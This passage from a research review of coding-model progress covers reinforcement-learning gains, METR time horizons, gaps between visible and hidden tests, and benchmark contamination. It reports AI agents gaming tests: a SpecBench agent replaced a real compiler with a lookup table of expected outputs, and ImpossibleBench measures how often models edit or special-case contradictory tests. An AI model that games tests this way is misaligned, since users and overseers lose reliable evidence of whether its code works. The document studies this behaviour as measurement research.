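|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pass rate on one attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five points. That share fell partly because training makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts produce fewer new approaches. Yue and colleagues made the trained models answer more randomly to compensate, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

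One reply is that these models trained too briefly. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model had been weakest.

Another reply is that a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can guess the right answer despite faulty reasoning, because the answer is often a single whole number. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its starting model on competition mathematics, even when both models had many attempts at each problem.

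Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems. On school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. The samples of competition problems were tiny, with sound solutions to five of six for the starting model and four of six for the trained one. The objection matters less for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by accident. It matters more if the tests are weak. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, 128 wrong attempts have a 72% chance of producing at least one false success.

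The dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the training problems, can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The most reasonable reading is that short training on a fixed set of problems mainly improves reliability, and that longer or better-organised training can also teach a model to solve new problems.

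These results don't settle what changes between generations of commercial models, because Yue and colleagues isolated one stage of training. A new release may also have a new base model, new data and much more reinforcement learning than these small models received. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, does extend the range of problems a model can solve. The distilled model beat its starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

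### How small improvements add up

Even if newer models only became more reliable, they could complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability q, and any error ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. It therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln q steps.

| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
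|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 steps | 13% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can handle. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. But a model that goes from 37% to 61% on hundred-step tasks may only have halved its rate of slips, so the gain alone doesn't show that it generalises better.

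The formula implies that going from Opus 4.5's 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified to Opus 5's 97.0% would require cutting slips per step to about a ninth. This assumes that all 500 tasks have the same number of steps and that slips are the only cause of failure, but the result is the same whatever the number of steps. Such a large fall would not be absurd over four releases, given how sharply surface mistakes on *RoadmapBench* fell between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 alone.

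The formula assumes that models never fix their mistakes, but coding agents often do. For an agent, q is best understood as the chance of finishing a step without leaving a mistake unfixed. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of steps and fixes half of them has a q of 0.99. If it learns to fix three quarters of them, q rises to 0.995 and the task length doubles, even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

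### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that only slips could cause failure. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. If the first two words stand for 42 and −17, the correct answers are 42 and then 25.

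All the Qwen and Gemma models in the first experiment, except the two smallest, were nearly perfect on the first step. Their accuracy then fell quickly. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, though the task required no extra knowledge.

The models also got worse at individual steps as they went along, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Sinha and colleagues marked a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so an earlier wrong total didn't make later steps count as wrong. They considered two explanations for the decline, that long conversations are harder in general and that a model makes more errors after seeing its own. To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier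 answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost no trouble. When the history contained errors, accuracy dropped further, and increasing model size did not fix this. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

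Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning first did not remove the effect of earlier wrong answers. But the Qwen3 thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest it may help that the models reason afresh at each turn, without referring back to earlier answers.

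Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could add no more than six with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

Developers now train most leading models to reason before answering, so these models probably no longer have the strongest form of the problem. But that is an inference from one family of 2025 models on a task of adding numbers, and coding is harder because an agent that forgets its earlier reasoning still has to work with the files it has written, including any errors in them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found some early progress on real tasks. They read about 30 failed runs from each of two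 models, a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed.

Other effects of length remain even in reasoning models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two of these models tasks in which software could check each step. Doubling the number of steps made the models do worse on the first half, even though those steps hadn't changed. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A model therefore doesn't have a fixed success rate per step, because the same step is harder in a longer task.

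Models have also improved at working without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that OpenAI's model can complete half the time this way at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work. An earlier forecast based on the same tasks was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The improvement was clear on puzzles that require several steps in sequence. These tasks don't test whether seeing its own errors makes the model less accurate, but the results suggest that the six-number limit of 2025 is out of date.

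### METR's time horizon

The research group METR measures something close to this length on realistic tasks, and uses human working time instead of steps. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, including most of the longest, it relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results:

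chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

Most of the values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

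| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

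The horizon grew about sevenfold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, but the exact values are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, because the best models were solving nearly all of them.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

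Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the horizons, because an error in the human times affects every model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in those times could lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Is the failure rate constant?

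In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that METR's early data looked like radioactive decay, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

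Under Ord's model, the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success about one seventieth. For Opus 4.5, that would mean 1.7 hours at 80% and less than five minutes at 99%. If Ord is right, a single number describes how good an agent is, and progress consists of lowering its failure rate.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This gap is wider than a constant failure rate predicts, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would suggest from their performance on long ones. Later analysts fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task, and found that it falls as the task goes on for leading models. According to Zhao, Ord gave up his constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

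But the wider gap doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes. The first is 4.5 times the second, well inside the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

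Zhao proved that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a constant, a falling and even a rising failure rate can all produce exactly the same curve, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. When that happens, we can't tell which one produced it by collecting more data of the same kind.

Repeated runs can help because they show how much tasks differ. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the result depends mostly on the task, whereas a mixture of passes and failures suggests chance. Zhao cites separate work that used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks in METR's data and found that the failure rate rises during a task. However, such corrections assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one, and his own experiments contradicted this. It therefore remains unclear whether agents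 become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

### What a longer horizon means for generalisation

Fewer slips alone could explain a longer horizon. Halving a constant failure rate would double both the 50% and 80% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that the two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. But improvement on hard problems could also produce this pattern.

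Results on individual tasks are more informative. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had been random slips, with an even chance on every task, it would have failed six attempts out of six on only one task in 64. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's whole data set were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

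So whether an agent passes depends more on the task than on chance. When a newer model starts to pass tasks that an older one failed on every run, the main reason is unlikely to be that it makes fewer random slips. Fewer slips could still play a part, because some slips are consistent. A model that always omits the same import will fail the same tasks every time. Six runs is also a small sample, since a model that can solve a task 5% of the time will still fail all six about three times in four.

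On the longest tasks, a model can solve far more problems occasionally than it solves reliably. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A benchmark that allowed one attempt per task would have given it a score between those two numbers and would not have shown that it could solve most of the tasks within a few tries.

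The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the human times for METR's tasks with their difficulty for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also counts against the number of steps as the full explanation, since a half-hour task should give a model many more chances to make a mistake than a two-minute one.

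METR chose tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly easy to score automatically, which makes them easier to train on. As with heavy training on Django bug reports, training on such tasks could lengthen a model's time horizon without helping much with unfamiliar codebases or with requests that leave many requirements unstated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lag on tasks that call for judgment, and that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original set.

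Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that gap at more than a hundredfold. He projects that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, while OpenAI's data on its own research work imply a horizon of about 12 minutes. This probably overstates the contrast, because the first figure is extrapolated from other benchmarks and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If just over a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

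OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. If the agents made slips at the same hourly rate on both kinds of task, that couldn't explain such a large difference unless the coding tasks were much longer.

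## Does code that passes the visible tests also work on cases the model has not seen?

Most of the results so far count a task as solved if the code passes its tests. Tests cover only a few of the inputs a program might receive, so code can pass every test and still fail in use. If newer models generalise better, their code should also work on inputs the tests leave out.

Liu, Xia and colleagues showed how much a short list of tests can miss in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Their tool, EvalPlus, adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval task, it used ChatGPT to generate inputs likely to expose errors, made many small changes to those inputs, and compared every program's output with the reference solution's. By their count, the average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drops in pass@k were between 19% and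 29%, depending on k.

In one task, the program must return the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the values correctly but then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't keep its members in order. The values happened to stay in order in all of the original tests, so the program passed. But when both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

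The extra tests also changed the ranking. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones, so weak tests can hide real differences between models as well as inflate their scores.

For functions this short, newer models have mostly stopped writing code that passes the visible tests but fails on other cases. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, gave the HumanEval tasks to two recent Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Working only from the descriptions, both models solved about 90% of the tasks under the EvalPlus tests. They may have memorised some solutions, since the tasks have been public since 2021, and larger programs are a harder test.

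### Features that work alone but not together

A coding agent can usually see some tests and keep revising its code until they pass. The visible-hidden gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, and it measures how much the visible results overstate the quality of the code. A small gap doesn't always mean the code is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

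*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests across 30 large tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine those features without adding new requirements, and the reference solutions pass both sets.

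One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check each kind of instruction separately, while a hidden test might use several at once, as in this invented query:

```sql
SELECT departments.city, AVG(employees.salary)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city
HAVING AVG(employees.salary) > 50000;
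```

`JOIN` matches each employee to a department, `GROUP BY` collects the employees by city, and `HAVING` keeps only the cities where the average salary is above 50,000. Agents often wrote separate code for each instruction. In one such database, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. (The task has only 11 hidden tests, so the exact figure means little.)

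Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 attempts with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. Strong and weak models alike had nearly perfect visible scores, so only the hidden tests could distinguish them. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but every model had some gap. The trend also poorly predicts the gap for any particular model. For example, Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own harness, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

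Gaps were wider on larger programs. The widest gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine in ten attempts stayed below, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual results (R² = 0.21).

Some of this gap arises because failures compound, as they do in long tasks. If each feature works 97% of the time, a test that needs four of them will pass 0.97⁴ of the time, or 89%, even if the features never interfere with each other, which leaves a gap of about 8 points. For the pass rate to fall to 35% this way, each feature would have to fail almost a quarter of the time, and the visible tests would have caught that. The wide gaps must therefore come mostly from features that work alone but not together,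 or from code written specifically to pass the visible tests.

*SpecBench* included two pairs of successive versions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. Comparing the models within each pair would give the most direct evidence on whether newer models have smaller gaps, but the paper only plots these models on a chart and doesn't discuss the pairs. Its conclusions are therefore about stronger and weaker models, which is not quite the same as newer and older ones.

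### Is a gap a sign of cheating?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, in one attempt at the C compiler task, the agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, like the lookup table for odd numbers in the first section. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

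Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that didn't work together or had missed unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues accept that the failures on the SQL task weren't deliberate, but their measure still counts them as reward hacking.

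An earlier version of their work, on code that speeds up calculations on graphics chips, has the same problem. In 74% of cases, the agent made a piece of code faster when run in isolation without speeding up the full training job that used it. Some of those agents may have gamed the measurement, but even a real improvement to one part of a program often does little for the speed of the whole.

A gap can also arise when the tests don't check for a certain kind of error. Under human supervision, Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler and checked it against a standard collection of more than 900 programs. On *SpecBench*, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well, including those that combined features, but it accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. The standard collection checks only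 that valid programs work, so it would not have exposed this fault.

Even the 83.3% pass rate overstates how well the compiler handles unseen cases, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from that same collection, which the compiler already passed in full. That means it passed about two thirds of the other 149.

Whether an agent cheated by storing the answers or failed to make its features work together matters little for generalisation, because either way the program fails on cases it should handle. The difference matters more for predicting what a newer model will do. A model that is better at engineering should be better at making features work together, but it won't necessarily store the answers less often.

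Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests that combine features to the visible set. On the SQL task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could combine the features once they had tests for the combinations. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The gap alone is hard to interpret, because harder visible tests can shrink it just by lowering the visible score.

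### What models take from the tests they see

Showing a model the tests raises its score. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (*Artificial or Just Artful?*, 2025) gave five small models 148 difficult Python tasks, with and without the tests. Without them, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on one attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%, a range that includes trials in which the prompt told them not to use the tests.

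The task descriptions were short, and tests often contain details that a programmer would need, so the models may have used the tests for those details rather than copying the answers. Because the same tests graded the code, we can't tell from these scores whether it worked on anything else.

The experiment by Liang and colleagues avoids this problem by removing every input that the model had seen from the grading. They gave models the same task with no examples, with example inputs only, with correct examples, or with examples whose outputs were wrong. These are the pass rates on MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks with extra tests from EvalPlus:

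| | No examples | Inputs only | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66% | 69% | 74% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 69% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72% | 76% | 80% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |

Correct examples helped every model handle inputs it hadn't seen, so the models had learned something general from them. But the examples made no clear difference on harder programming-contest problems.

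Wrong examples lowered the scores of the two larger, newer models far more than those of the older Qwen2.5-Coder. The grading left out the inputs used in those examples, so a program that only stored their wrong outputs would still have passed. The low scores therefore mean that the wrong examples also changed how the programs handled other inputs. The newer models rely more on examples than Qwen2.5-Coder does, so they also benefit more from correct ones.

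Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could work out a rule from examples. A request to remove duplicates from a list, for instance, doesn't specify the order of the result. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, one prompt gave the answer as 3, 1, 2, which keeps the original order, and another gave it as 1, 2, 3, which sorts the values. A model succeeded only if the programs it wrote for both prompts gave correct results on new lists. The test had 120 such pairs of prompts, based on 20 kinds of ambiguity.

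Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded on 11% of the pairs, Qwen3.5 9B on 24%, Qwen3.6 27B on 61% and Qwen3.8 27B on 66%. The two 27-billion-parameter models wrote both programs correctly every time when the description stated the rule, so they could write the programs and failed only at inferring the rule from the examples.

Most of the rise could be due to size, since the first three models differ in size. Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 have the same number of parameters, and the difference between them was within the margin of error (5.3 points, interval −5.6 to 17.5). The newer model was no better on MBPP+ either. This is the closest these experiments come to a fair comparison of generations, and it shows no clear progress, although Liang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning mode.

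Giving models example tests that catch more faulty programs doesn't necessarily help them write better code. For 180 tasks, Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of a collection of faulty programs with sets that caught 62%. Models wrote about equally good code from either set, with differences between −0.6 and 1.1 points.

### When models write their own tests

Bug reports rarely come with a test, so some repair systems have the model write one and use it to check its patch. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable these tests are on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude's patches passed its own tests on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed.

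Part of the problem is the models' tests, which may have been wrong or too easy. If a model misreads a bug report, it can build the same mistake into both the patch and the test, and the patch will then pass. Ahmed and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of bad tests from that of narrow patches.

When a patch failed the model's test, the system let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Claude got 22 more patches to pass its own tests this way, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already been correct before revision. Revision also broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five solved tasks.

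In one Django task, the revised patch fit the model's test too closely. A page displayed the value `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The model's test checked exactly that value, and the revised patch displayed it correctly. A hidden test used a value that can't be written as JSON. Django should have shown it in its ordinary Python form, but the patch showed the placeholder for an empty field.

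The revised patches were for tasks on which the first attempt had already failed its test. Those tasks were probably harder than average, so the 64% failure rate among revised patches doesn't prove that revision makes code less general. When the model couldn't see the test and was told only whether it had passed, more than half of the revisions that passed it still failed the hidden tests. Even when the models could work with the benchmark's own tests for the bug, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else.

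### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

The gap between a model's scores on visible and hidden tests can't show how often it deliberately exploits the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. In one version, a single test requires the wrong result, and in the other, two checks require different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent not to change the tests and to stop if it finds a faulty one. An agent that passes has therefore almost certainly broken the rules, either by editing the tests or by writing code that treats them as special cases.

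On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with one wrong test, the agents "passed" surprisingly often:

| Model | Pass rate on impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| o3 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 76% |

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited the tests more, but that the newer Claude models did so less than Sonnet 3.7. The problem hadn't disappeared, though. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as one of their sources on code that passes the visible tests but fails to generalise.

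The jump from o3 to GPT-5 is smaller than it looks. When a single test disagrees with a bug report, the test could reasonably be taken to show what the project's developers really want. That ambiguity doesn't arise when two checks contradict each other, which makes the task impossible. On those tasks, the rates of rule-breaking solutions were still high but much closer together, at 49% for o3 and 54% for GPT-5.

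The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92% of the time when instructed to pass them all, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and report any faulty test. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving agents a formal way to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Opus 4.1.

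### Ability and inclination

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models, while *ImpossibleBench* found more exploits in them. These results are compatible, because a stronger model can solve more tasks without exploiting the tests and is also better at exploiting them when it can't solve a task.

Suppose a model exploits the tests only when it fails to find an honest solution. Let p be its chance of solving an ordinary task honestly, t its chance of trying an exploit when it can't, and s the chance that the exploit works. It will then pass a share (1 − p) × t × s of ordinary tasks by exploiting the tests. On impossible tasks p is zero, so the share is t × s. Here are three invented models:

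| | Honest solutions (p) | Tries an exploit (t) | Exploit works (s) | Exploits on ordinary tasks | Exploits on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| More able, equally inclined | 90% | 40% | 90% | 3.6% | 36% |
| More able, half as inclined | 90% | 20% | 90% | 1.8% | 18% |

The model in the second row has no greater tendency to cheat than the old model. Its exploits fall by almost two thirds on ordinary tasks but nearly double on impossible ones. The model in the third row has half the old model's tendency to cheat, but about as many exploits on impossible tasks.

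A higher rate on *ImpossibleBench* is therefore hard to interpret, since greater skill alone could produce it. A lower rate in a more capable model is better evidence about its tendency to try exploits. Sonnet 4 was presumably at least as able as Sonnet 3.7 to make an exploit work, so its lower rate suggests a weaker tendency to try. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt changed, and this must also reflect a weaker tendency, because changing the prompt doesn't remove the skill.

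It is still unclear why models differ in their inclination to exploit tests. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* reports that models from different companies favour different exploits: Claude models mostly edit the tests, while OpenAI's use a wider range of methods. If the tendency came only from model size, the models would probably behave more alike.

None of this can explain much of the rise in SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench doesn't show the model its grading tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, the rate of successful exploits fell almost to zero. A model could still pass a hidden test without working out the fix itself if it remembered the test or the published fix from its training data, or found that fix while working. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reports that benchmark scores can partly reflect this kind of access to known fixes.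 It found such reward hacking far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same increase.

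## How much of the gain comes from having seen the answers?

Every SWE-bench task is a bug that a public project has already fixed, so a model can reproduce a fix from its training data. A recent copy of Django contains most of the answers to the Django tasks.

### How answers get into training data

Developers train models on public code, so a model can learn a fix from a project's source code even if the benchmark isn't in its training data. Release notes and online discussions describe many of the same changes. The benchmark is also public, and it stores each issue with its human fix and tests. OpenAI recommends that benchmark authors protect such files with passwords and that developers filter their training data for canary strings, but neither measure removes the fix from Django's own code. Canary strings are unique markers that authors put in benchmark files so that developers can filter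 them out.

A model can also be exposed to answers later in training, through automatically graded tasks. If those tasks overlap with a benchmark, the model may learn what the benchmark's tests check for.

A newer model has usually had more chances to train on the answers. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so training data collected before then may include Django's code but can't include the benchmark. Later training data can include more and more copies and discussion of it.

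*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such copies by training small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Scores barely changed with up to ten copies but jumped at around 100. For any given number of copies, larger models benefited more. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the training text.

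Newer commercial models tend to be trained on more copies of benchmark problems and solutions, but also on far more other data, so this experiment doesn't settle whether contamination helps them more than older models. It does suggest that SWE-bench is vulnerable to contamination, since the models recalled short solutions more reliably than long ones, and most human fixes in SWE-bench Verified are only a few lines long.

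When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, so the memorised answers didn't help even with close variants. However, the largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition problems without memorised answers, so it lacked the ability to complete a solution it only partly remembered. A model that can already write most of a fix may need to remember only one name to finish it.

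### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every issue the engineers flagged.

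The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected valid solutions over details of how they were written. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails at once. In another 26, the tests were too wide. The human fix for one SymPy function resolved three separate issues and the tests check all three, but the model is given only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

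The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. A model can also get the fix wrong on a flawed task, so the flaws don't explain every failure on those tasks.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). The model then reasoned about what the hidden tests would check.

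To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the human fix and the tests in front of it, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Other models judged how much each answer revealed and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples aren't equally convincing:

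- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It produced the correct change to Django's rule for valid usernames, replacing `$` with `\Z`, along with the right line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact line from the human fix, including a check for a missing password that the title doesn't mention.
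- Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. But the human fix deleted those lines. They were part of Astropy before the fix, so Opus may have remembered an old copy of the library instead of the answer, and an agent working on the task would see the same lines anyway.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, but it concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training and no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development. Its evidence for that conclusion is much weaker than its evidence that the tests are faulty. The 31 surprising solutions account for 6.2 points, about the same as the whole six-month rise, but an earlier model may have solved some of them too.

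### How faulty tests reward memory

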